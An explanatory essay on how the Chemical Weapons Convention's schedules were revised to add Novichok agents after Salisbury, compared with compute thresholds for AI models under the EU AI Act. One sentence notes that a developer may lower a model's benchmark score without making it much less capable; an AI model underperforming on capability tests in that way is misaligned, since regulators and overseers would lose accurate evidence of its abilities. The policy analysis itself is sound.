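# The slow revision of the chemical weapons schedules and what it means for AI thresholds

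## What are the chemical weapons schedules, and what is an AI threshold?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. Inspectors cannot look for every chemical in every plant, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. AI regulators cannot examine every model either, so some governments have set a threshold, usually an amount of computation used in training, above which a developer must give them information and test the model. Schedules and thresholds have to be concrete enough for officials to check, but they become outdated as chemists find poisons that are not listed and engineers find ways to build stronger models with less computation. The Convention's members first agreed to add chemicals to the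 schedules in 2019, twenty-two years after the treaty took effect and a year after somebody used an unlisted nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Whether AI thresholds can avoid a similar delay depends largely on who is allowed to change them and how quickly they can do so.

### The three schedules

The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members promise to destroy any chemical weapons they hold and never to develop, produce or use them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, collects their declarations and carries out inspections.

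The schedules, in an annex to the treaty, sort chemicals by weighing the danger of each against its legitimate use in industry. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, or that otherwise pose a high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes the nerve agent sarin, mustard gas and the plant toxin ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a choking agent also used to make plastics. Each schedule includes ingredients as well as finished poisons.

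The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* set no toxicity level above which a chemical must be scheduled. They list criteria that members "shall" take into account, and much of the difference between the schedules is in one verb. A Schedule 1 chemical is toxic enough that its properties *would* enable its use as a weapon, a Schedule 2 chemical has properties that *could*, and a Schedule 3 chemical has properties that *might*. Governments therefore cannot settle where a chemical belongs with a laboratory result and have to reach a judgment together.

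Some entries in the schedules describe a whole family of chemicals, and every member of the family counts as listed. This is why schedules that take only a few minutes to read can cover so many chemicals. The OPCW's online database holds 35,942 scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and member states had declared 2,236 of them by the end of 2023.

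### What listing triggers

Scheduled chemicals are subject to declarations, inspections and limits on transfer, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, allows a state to hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (protective purposes include testing gas masks). The main facility that makes them is subject to systematic inspection and monitoring by on-site instruments. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment crosses a border, and the receiving state may not pass the chemical on to a third state. National law applies these rules to firms and individuals. In Britain, for example, making, holding or using a Schedule 1 chemical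 without a government licence is an offence.

For the other two schedules, the duties depend on quantity. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it, and routine inspection becomes possible above 200 tonnes. For the most tightly controlled group within Schedule 2, the corresponding figures are 1 kilogram and 10 kilograms. The UK government also requires firms to report smaller amounts, in any quantity, towards a national total, but those reports alone do not lead to inspections.

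Trade rules follow the same gradient. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar, explains that since April 2000 members have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, apart from some low-concentration products and consumer goods. Members may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to a state outside the treaty if that state certifies what it will do with them and who the end user is. Neither schedule sets a general limit on how much a country may import or export. Listing therefore subjects most scheduled chemicals to paperwork and inspections without banning them.

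### The general-purpose criterion

The ban does not depend on the schedules. Article II of the treaty, in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses unrelated to poisoning people.

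Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that it applies to any chemical, whether or not it appears on a schedule, and the annex itself warns that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a commentary on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website, says the definition is meant to prohibit toxic chemicals that nobody yet knows about as well as familiar ones.

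Chlorine shows how the criterion works. It is on none of the three schedules and industry uses it worldwide, but it has also been used as a weapon in recent years, as the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but the same tank is a chemical weapon if its holder intends to gas a village with it. The treaty covers this use without needing an amendment.

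Routine inspections mostly don't look for unlisted chemicals. An inspector can test a sample for sarin but not for what someone intends to do with it, so these inspections work from the lists. The treaty does cover some plants that make only unlisted chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* describes the rules, which apply to sites that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one from a group that the treaty singles out. Governments must give the OPCW a list of these sites, and its staff visit a random selection of the larger ones. But the host government gets at least five days' warning, a visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors aim in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. They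 use any samples they take to check for undeclared *scheduled* chemicals.

A state that made a small stock of an unlisted nerve agent would thus break the treaty as clearly as one that made sarin, but the treaty's routine checks would not cover it. The Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed, were in this position until the 2019 additions to the schedules took effect the following year. Other members could accuse a state of holding them and demand a special inspection under Article IX of the treaty, but they would first have needed their own reason to suspect it.

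### FLOP, training compute and the European threshold

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means running data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its output. This is all arithmetic, and each step, such as one multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

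FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed, but the two are easy to confuse because engineers also rate chips in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at that rate would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year, and more in practice because chips seldom run at their full rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices.

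A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model (roughly, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators are to judge this with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because that judgment is hard to make, the Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025.

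The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission may also impose these duties on a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new legislative procedure.

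Even when a threshold is a count of operations, people can disagree about which operations to include. A recital to the Act includes those used to improve a model after its main training run, such as by fine-tuning it on further data. Heim and Koessler would leave these out. In 2024 fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and a rule that counted it would require many downstream firms to measure a model again each time they adapted it. Heim and Koessler accept that such improvements could raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but think capability tests are the right way to detect those gains.

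### Why lawmakers chose compute

When these rules were new, Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for basing the threshold on compute. Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and will have estimated it before starting because a large run costs millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore know before training that a model will cross the threshold, and can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold does not affect university groups and small firms.

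Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is connected with what a model can do. The evidence for that connection comes from scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting data, falls fairly regularly as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more and come to rely on it more heavily. Heim and Koessler grant that all three correlations are imperfect. Capabilities sometimes appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself, neither of which depends on training compute. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had gone further the same year, questioning whether compute tracks risk well enough and warning that thresholds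 built on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that any weakening of the link would probably be gradual.

Because compute is a crude measure, they proposed using a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Crossing it should trigger duties that are fairly cheap to meet, such as notification and testing. Safeguards are more expensive, so decisions about which ones a model needs would depend on a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do in tests, such as breaking into computer systems unaided. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger that worries lawmakers, but it is harder to use as a first filter because the tests are laborious and mostly can't be run until the model exists. A developer may also be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less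 capable, whereas cutting the training compute, with the same methods, does produce a weaker model.

Chemical weapons schedules and AI compute thresholds are both proxies that determine what gets scrutiny. The schedules use a chemical's identity as a proxy for the risk that somebody will make a weapon of it, and the European threshold uses the number of operations used to train a model as a proxy for capabilities that could do large-scale harm. Neither proxy defines what is forbidden, so a company may lawfully produce phosgene, or train a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, as long as it meets the duties that follow. Each law also has a wider test, based on purpose in the Convention and on high-impact capability in the AI Act. That test can cover a chemical or a model that the proxy misses, but only after somebody has found a reason to look.

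## How can the schedules be changed, and why did nobody add Novichok agents before 2018?

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected the schedules to need revision and gave members a fairly quick way to do it. If nobody objects, a chemical can be added, with full legal force, about a year after a government proposes it, without ratification by any parliament. Yet the first formal proposal to add Novichok agents came only in October 2018, ten years after a former Soviet chemist described them in a book and seven months after somebody used one in Salisbury. The treaty's procedure explains little of that delay, and much more of it comes from who knew about the agents, what they were willing to make public, and who had the right to propose a change.

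### Two ways to change the treaty

Article XV of the treaty provides two ways to change it (*Article XV Amendments*, on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website). A full amendment, which is needed to change the main articles, is very hard to pass. Any member may propose one, but only a special Amendment Conference can consider it, and that conference is held only if at least a third of the members (65 of 193) support it within 30 days of the proposal's circulation. A majority of all members (at least 97) must then vote in favour, with nobody voting against. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify the amendment, which takes effect 30 days after the last of them has done so. A single member can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and then failing to get it through its own parliament.

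The simplified change procedure requires no ratification and gives no state a veto. It applies to most of the treaty's annexes, provided the change is administrative or technical. The drafters excluded a few sensitive subjects, notably the rules for challenge inspections, which a member can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, must go through the simplified procedure. Adding a nerve agent to Schedule 1 therefore follows the same process as adjusting a deadline in the inspection rules, even if governments disagree bitterly about the nerve agent.

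A member starts the procedure by sending its proposed text to the OPCW's Director-General, with the information others need to judge it. The Director-General promptly forwards everything to the other members and to the Executive Council, the OPCW's body of 41 member states, and has 60 days to assess how the change would affect the rest of the treaty. The Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it, so it should have the Director-General's assessment for at least the last month of that period. Members then have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation becomes the decision. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of the approval. It binds all members, and Article XV has no provision for opting out.

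| Step when nobody objects | Latest day |
|---|---|
| A member submits its proposal | 0 |
| The Director-General completes the evaluation | 60 |
| The Executive Council issues its recommendation | 90 |
| The period for objections ends | 180 |
| The change takes effect | 360 |

The default process takes about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180), plus a few days for notices to reach governments. It can be much shorter, because the Council may finish early and may recommend a different length for the final period. The Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, may also recommend a different final period when a decision reaches it.

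If any member objects to the Council's recommendation, the Conference must decide the matter at its next session. A single objection therefore prevents a proposal from being either adopted or rejected automatically. If the objection arrives on the last permitted day, just after a yearly session has closed, the proposal could wait nearly twelve months for a vote. If adopted, the change would take effect 180 days later, roughly two years after the process began.

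Under Article VIII of the treaty, the Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The Conference must try to decide such matters by consensus. If it cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry the decision. Article XV treats a contested change to the annexes as a matter of substance, so this rule applies to a disputed chemical. A government that opposes a new entry can delay it and force an open vote, but blocking it takes more than a third of the votes.

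### The changes of 1999 and 2005

The 2019 decision on nerve agents was the first change to the schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), an article for the Arms Control Association, calls it the "first ever modification to the treaty", but members had already used the simplified procedure twice, both times to change the Verification Annex, which contains the rules for declarations and inspections. The opening pages of the OPCW's official edition of the Convention list both changes.

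The earlier of the two concerned saxitoxin, a marine toxin that causes a form of shellfish poisoning. It is on Schedule 1, so the 30-day notice rule for shipments applied even to the tiny amounts used in diagnostic kits, which was a nuisance for laboratories. In 1998 the OPCW held a technical seminar on how much saxitoxin legitimate users needed and how the transfer rules affected them, to help the Executive Council resolve the issue. Members then added a paragraph to the annex that lifts the 30-day requirement for shipments of five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. It took effect on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the treaty did.

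In January 2000, a number of members were still writing the saxitoxin change into national law, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). Finland was the first to report that it had finished, and it had timed its new law to take effect on the same day as the treaty change. The 360-day figure therefore covers only the treaty, and the rules that bind a company or a laboratory can take effect later.

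The next change was for Libya, which joined the Convention in 2004 and wanted to convert a former chemical weapons plant to make vaccines and medicines. The treaty had set a deadline of April 2003 for all such conversions. On 14 October 2004, the Executive Council recommended a new deadline for late joiners, and the change was in force within 109 days, by 31 January 2005, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Chemical Weapons Convention Enters into Force* (2005). Members had 90 of those days to object, so the final period must have shrunk from 180 days to about three weeks at most.

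These cases make it hard to blame the Article XV procedure for how long the original schedules lasted. Members knew how to use it from the treaty's third year, and could do so quickly. But both changes relaxed a rule to solve somebody's practical problem. Laboratories needed their samples, and Libya wanted its factory. Adding a nerve agent to Schedule 1 would have imposed new duties, and nobody was waiting for that change.

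### What governments knew about the agents

"Novichok" (Russian for "newcomer") refers to several families of nerve agents. Former Soviet weapons scientists have said that chemists began developing them in the 1970s at a research centre in Shikhany, on the Volga, under a programme code-named Foliant. Russia has always denied researching or producing them.

Western governments knew about both the programme and the agents by the 1990s, according to Costanzi and Koblentz. The treaty opened for signature in 1993, so there may have been time to put Novichok agents on the first version of Schedule 1. Costanzi and Koblentz say that Western governments did not try because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and methods, and because they did not want to advertise a new class of nerve agent to states or groups that might copy it. The article gives no source for this account, so it is better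 read as the informed judgement of two specialists than as established fact. It is consistent, though, with the fact that the same governments did not propose adding the agents over the following two decades.

It also fits the way the schedules work. A list that chemical companies must follow has to be public. Under Article XV, a government that proposes a new entry sends its text and supporting information to every other member, and nothing in the article allows it to make its case to the Director-General alone. The members include Russia, the main heir to the Soviet programme, so a Western government that proposed adding the Novichok agents would have had to show Moscow how much it knew. It would also have had to tell nearly two hundred other governments that these chemicals were worth worrying about.

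Some information about the agents became public anyway. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study by a former OPCW policy officer for the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that outsiders were writing about the agents long before Salisbury. Among other works, it cites a 1995 report on Russian chemical disarmament. The most important source was *State Secrets*, by Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the Soviet programme who became a whistleblower. The book gave what he said were the agents' chemical structures. It was probably published in 2008, the date given by Kelle and the OPCW's scientific advisers, though Costanzi and Koblentz give 2009 in their text and 2008 in their notes.

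From then on, anyone with a copy could read about a class of nerve agents that was mostly missing from the schedules, but they couldn't be sure the account was true. Kelle describes a literature in which authors gave different accounts of what the chemicals were, and in which he found no reliable data on how toxic they were, how to detect them or how to treat their victims. A government without its own intelligence had only a book by one defector from the programme and a good deal of speculation, while governments with better information kept it to themselves.

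### What the Scientific Advisory Board said

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is responsible for noticing scientific developments that matter to the treaty. Its independent experts advise the Director-General, and every five years they assess developments in science for the Review Conference, where members review the whole treaty. The board considered the Novichok agents in 2011, while preparing for the 2013 conference.

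The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) summarises Mirzayanov's claims about a new class of agents, reportedly very toxic and with no recorded industrial use. It notes that a few of the chemicals in his book already came under an entry in Schedule 2, while others were on no schedule. The Board did not make a technical assessment because it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information". Nobody had verified in the scientific literature that the agents existed or had the properties Mirzayanov described.

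The Board gave another reason for calm, saying that the treaty's general-purpose criterion already covered every possible candidate. Its chair, Stefan Mogl (2013), repeated the point in remarks to the Review Conference, which the OPCW published under the same title as the report. He said the Board was making no specific recommendation to review or amend the schedules, "as has been proposed by some observers". The idea of revising the schedules was therefore in circulation by 2013, but it came from observers, who have no standing under Article XV.

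Neither reason is as strong as it looks. Peer review is a sensible standard for most chemistry, but weapons programmes don't send their results to journals. If the Board would assess only published, peer-reviewed work, a secretly developed agent could meet its standard only after it was no longer secret. The Board did have reason to be cautious, because it had no intelligence service and it would have been reckless to advise governments about a family of poisons based on one memoir. However, the governments that could confirm or correct the memoir were not obliged to tell the Board anything.

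The appeal to the general-purpose criterion was correct in law, but the same report describes the criterion's practical limits. OPCW inspectors had to send samples to specialist laboratories to test for toxic chemicals outside the schedules, and the OPCW's certification tests for those laboratories did not cover new or unlisted poisons. The Board called this "a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons". Mogl added that if the OPCW strictly limited its reference database to scheduled chemicals, inspectors might miss other substances with weapons potential. The Board wanted the OPCW to fix the weakness with better laboratory methods. It did not connect the weakness to the question of what belonged on the schedules, although listing a chemical is the most direct way to get it into the database and inspectors' training.

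### Weighing the explanations

Leaving the agents off the schedules was only partly a reasoned choice. The Board had a defensible argument for not acting on what it knew, and members could point to it if asked. But "we cannot tell whether these agents exist" is a different claim from "the law already covers them", and would normally be a reason to find out more. The Board's report recommends further work on several other subjects, such as incapacitating chemicals for police use, but does not ask members for information about Novichok agents. The Board was also only advising the members, and Kelle's account gives no sign that they ever debated whether to list the agents, as they would have done if they had been making a choice.

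Resistance from industry, which often slows the regulation of chemicals, can hardly have mattered here. The Board knew of no industrial use for the agents, so listing them would have cost companies almost nothing. A dispute over salts shows what a real conflict with industry might look like. In 1998 most of the Board's members recommended that the treaty's rules treat a scheduled chemical and its salts alike, since they are generally about equally toxic. Meetings of government experts in 2000 and 2004 did not support this, and OPCW staff warned in 2011 that the change would affect declarations most for Schedule 3 chemicals, because industry uses their salts widely. The Board was still repeating its advice in 2012.

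That episode also shows how little the Board could do on its own. It held a firm scientific view for fourteen years, and nothing happened. Its advice on saxitoxin also led to no change. In 2010 the Board proposed extending the exemption for small samples to cover chemical analysis and the plant toxin ricin, and in 2012 it described the trouble that laboratories had had in shipping samples for an international exercise. The proposal was about as uncontroversial as a change to an arms control treaty can be, but it does not appear in the list of changes in the official edition of the Convention, which runs to 2020.

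Under Article XV, only a member state can propose a change. The Director-General evaluates proposals and may supply information about them, but cannot submit one, and neither can the Scientific Advisory Board. (The European Commission, by contrast, can itself begin a change to the AI Act's compute threshold.) This rule left it to governments to propose adding the Novichok agents. A few governments probably had good evidence but, if Costanzi and Koblentz are right, also had strong reasons to keep quiet. The rest had little evidence beyond a book. Russia, which was best placed to know what Soviet chemists had made, denied that the agents were Soviet, so it could hardly propose listing them.

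Secrecy is the most convincing explanation for the 1990s, when almost nothing was public. It is less clear why governments stayed silent after 2008, when Mirzayanov's structures were in print and the danger of spreading them had partly passed. One possible reason is that readers of the open literature could not tell which of the rival accounts was right, and a proposal from Washington or London would have helped them decide. Habit may explain the silence equally well, since governments that had said nothing for fifteen years needed a reason to start, and none seems to have found one before the Salisbury attack.

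The response to the Salisbury poisoning suggests that the reluctance was strong. In May 2018 the Director-General asked all members for information on new types of nerve agent, to help the Board with a new review. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged responding, and it sent publicly available scientific papers and patents. Others may have shared more in private. Concern about spreading dangerous knowledge still came up repeatedly in the discussions that followed, even though a nerve agent had nearly killed several people in Salisbury at least two months earlier.

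None of this proves that secrecy was decisive. The archives that would show what officials in Washington, London and Moscow thought about listing the agents are not open, and much of the same evidence fits a simpler explanation, that most governments never considered the matter. It is clearer that the deadlines in Article XV were not the obstacle, since they start to run only when a member makes a proposal, and for twenty-one years no member made one for any chemical. At most, the procedure may have deterred some governments from making a proposal. A Western state that considered listing the agents before 2018 would have had to expect an objection from Russia, a contested session of the Conference and a search for a two-thirds majority, over chemicals it preferred not to discuss.

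Members had so little practice at revising the schedules that some were unsure how to begin. On 4 April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, the Executive Council met to discuss it, and Guatemala asked the OPCW's staff to tell members whether the incident might call for the Article XV procedure. According to Kelle, this was the first time any member had mentioned a possible amendment of the schedules. Two weeks later, Italy wanted the staff, the Scientific Advisory Board and the members' working group on industry to propose the necessary measures. At the same meeting, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a decision on changing the schedules. Kelle points out that those who called on the staff to prepare an amendment had not fully grasped that one or more governments would have to request it formally, which none did for another six months.

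## How were Novichok agents added, and did that close the gap?

The new entries took effect 826 days after the Salisbury attack and 600 days after three governments formally proposed a change. They added an enormous number of possible chemicals to Schedule 1, including, according to diplomats from the countries that proposed the change, the one used in Salisbury. Just over two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was on no schedule. Members had closed the part of the gap that Salisbury exposed, but left open a related part that two specialists had warned about earlier that year.

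### From the attack to a proposal

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had moved to Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. Two police officers also fell ill. At the end of June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle in the nearby town of Amesbury. Sturgess sprayed her wrists with it, became ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In December 2025 an independent inquiry found Russia responsible for Sturgess's death. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Chris Rampling, reminded other members of this finding the following March in his *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

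At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples in Salisbury, and several independent laboratories confirmed the British findings. The OPCW's public summary did not call the chemical a Novichok agent. As Kelle points out, the amended schedule does not use the word either. Its entries give only chemical descriptions, although diplomats and scientists use the name.

When the Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the subject again in 2018, the published evidence was hardly better than in 2011, but the Board now advised members to consider changing the schedules. It found no commercial source or current use for any of the chemical families it reviewed. The main change since 2011 was that somebody had used one of the agents, and the Board no longer treated the lack of peer-reviewed papers as a reason to wait.

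The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the attack. (Some accounts give 25 October, which is the date of the OPCW document that circulated the proposal.)

### Two rival proposals

The joint proposal covered two families of agents that Vil Mirzayanov had described in his book. The Director-General completed the evaluation on 14 December, one day before the deadline, and found no obstacle to listing them. On 14 January 2019, 90 days after the three governments submitted their proposal, the Executive Council recommended it by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision, putting its disagreement on record without blocking the others.

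By then Russia had submitted its own proposal. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the submission date as 29 November 2018, although Kelle gives 30 November, as do Costanzi and Koblentz. The OPCW did not publish the details, which became public only in August 2019, when the US Department of Commerce asked American companies how the new listings might affect them.

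The Russian package had five elements. Two covered small parts of the families in the joint proposal, and a third was a single agent that Mirzayanov had also described. The fourth was a group of carbamates, a chemically unrelated class that attacks the nervous system in a similar way. The United States had studied these carbamates during the Cold War but never made them into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some publications had identified, without proof, as Novichok agents.

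The choice of carbamates was probably partly political. Russia had been citing scientific papers and patents as evidence that Western countries might have invented the Novichok agents, though Kelle says the documents could not show this. An entry based on American military research would have put chemicals studied by the US military on Schedule 1 beside those developed by the Soviet Union. That doesn't make the carbamates a bad choice, since Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed their addition and wanted members to list more of them.

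On 25 February 2019, the Council voted down Russia's five-element package because of the fifth element. OPCW staff had concluded that the chemicals in that element did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1, and Kelle adds that specialists thought them unlikely to have been used in Salisbury. The Council saw no obstacle to the other four elements, but Russia had submitted all five together.

### Objections and a bargain

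Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April 2019, 85 days after the Council had backed it and with the 90-day period for objections almost over. Burundi objected the same day to the rejection of the Russian package. Under the treaty's rules, both proposals then had to go to the next yearly session of the Conference of the States Parties, in November.

Russia suggested talks with the three sponsors on 30 April, hoping to merge the proposals into one compromise text. The sponsors took part in consultations but insisted on separate decisions. Costanzi and Koblentz say that Russia realized its fifth element would not win enough support. On 24 September, it submitted a new version of its proposal without that element.

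The Conference took up both proposals on 27 November. No delegation asked to speak, and the formal business took seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a report from the session by the disarmament analyst Richard Guthrie. The chair brought down the gavel once for both proposals, so neither side had to let the other's through first and trust that its own would follow. The delegates applauded. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that members adopted both by consensus. When the session turned to the budget, however, Russia and China objected forcefully and the United States called for a roll-call vote.

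The Director-General notified all members on 10 December, which started the final 180 days. Kelle gives 20 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, but the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June, which is 180 days after the notice.

| Date | Event | Days since attack | Days since joint proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 | – |
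| 16 October 2018 | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | 226 | 0 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russian proposal | 270 | 44 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council rejects the Russian package | 358 | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 401 | 175 |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia drops its fifth element | 569 | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 633 | 407 |
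| 7 June 2020 | Changes take effect | 826 | 600 |

The longest wait was the 232 days between the objections and the Conference's decision. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have taken effect in about 360 days, in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months. Members did gain from the delay, because the final text includes the carbamates and the additional Novichok agent, which the Council had rejected along with the rest of Russia's package. But the agreement depended on Russia dropping an element that could not pass, and on the sponsors accepting additions that required no sacrifice from them. A dispute over chemicals with industrial uses might have been harder to resolve.

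### Broad families and short lists

The joint proposal and Russia's proposal both sought to list Novichok agents, but they defined them differently. The joint proposal described each family by a template with a fixed core and four parts that can vary within limits, so it covers even chemicals that nobody has made. Kelle estimates that the family descriptions cover about 300 billion possible chemicals, based on multiplying the options for the variable parts. The estimate excludes some permitted variations that would make the number theoretically unlimited. Russia's proposal set much tighter limits, and Kelle counts only seven chemicals in the two elements that overlapped with the joint proposal.

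A template is hard to evade because a chemist who slightly alters a listed agent will usually end up with another member of the same family. But the family may also include chemicals that are not very poisonous. Russia made this criticism, pointing to the examples in the joint proposal, which lay at the outer edge of what the templates allowed. The criticism mattered little in practice in this case, because the Board had found no peaceful use for the families and few people would have had to declare harmless members of them. A template that covered widely used industrial chemicals would cause far more unnecessary paperwork.

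Templates are also harder for officials to apply. A customs officer can look up a chemical's name or registry number on a short list, but needs a chemist or suitable software to tell whether the chemical fits a template. Kelle says researchers have described such software, but people without a chemistry degree still need tools they can use routinely, and governments would have to agree on how to test and approve them.

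A template can also reveal less than naming individual chemicals. The examples in the joint proposal had not appeared in the open literature on Novichok agents, and the proposal did not use that name. Listing a broad family therefore let governments put the dangerous chemicals on a public list without singling them out. The sponsors may have had other reasons for choosing this form, but it reduces the secrecy problem that had probably discouraged earlier proposals.

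Short lists are easier to agree on and enforce because everyone knows exactly what they cover, but a small change to a listed chemical can produce an unlisted one. The final text includes both individual chemicals and broad families. OPCW staff folded Russia's seven chemicals into the two broad families, with three given as examples, and gave the additional Novichok agent its own entry. Kelle notes that this agent already came under a broad entry in Schedule 2, so the change moved it to a stricter list. The carbamates form a separate entry made up of two families.

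In April 2020, before the changes took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz identified gaps the changes would leave. They wanted members to widen the entry for the single agent to its whole family, like the other two entries, because otherwise somebody could develop a close relative that Schedule 1 did not cover. They also asked members to add another family that Mirzayanov had described but neither proposal included. They recommended a survey of carbamates, since researchers had reported many toxic ones outside the two listed families.

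### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Navalny was poisoned in Russia in August 2020. Germany, where doctors were treating him, asked the OPCW for help, and analysis of his samples found a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. It had features of two of the new entries, the broad family that includes the Salisbury agent and the single-chemical entry, but neither covered it. This is close to the description of the family that Costanzi and Koblentz had asked members to add four months earlier.

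No list will ever be complete, as Kelle concludes from the case, but this omission was avoidable. The missing family was in Mirzayanov's book, and Kelle notes that the open literature had discussed it as a possible group of Novichok agents. If members had added it as a third broad family, the agent used on Navalny would probably have been on Schedule 1. The joint proposal seems to have concentrated on the Salisbury agent and its nearest relatives, and the Russian one added only scattered examples from elsewhere. Neither was a systematic attempt to identify the known agents still unlisted.

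A better list probably would not have protected Navalny or made Russia more cooperative. Russia first proposed that OPCW experts visit to help clarify what had happened. The visit never took place, although the Director-General repeatedly confirmed that a team was ready. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used the treaty's clarification procedure to put questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address them. The following month 55 members repeated the request. They could have demanded a challenge inspection, but Kelle doubts that it would have proved conclusively who was responsible. None of these steps depended on whether the agent was on a schedule.

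### National laws and later changes

The changes bound every member from 7 June 2020, but some governments took much longer to apply them at home. They came into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021). That was 243 days after they became binding under the treaty and nearly three years after the attack, even though Canada had co-sponsored the proposal. Thailand was still consulting on its own changes in May 2026, almost six years after the treaty change.

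Adding reference data also took time. Laboratories identify an unknown chemical partly by comparing its measurements with those of known substances, and the OPCW keeps a database for this purpose. The Council approved batches of new data on scheduled chemicals in March 2021, three years after Salisbury, and in March 2022. Kelle cites both decisions as evidence that the new nerve agents are now in the database.

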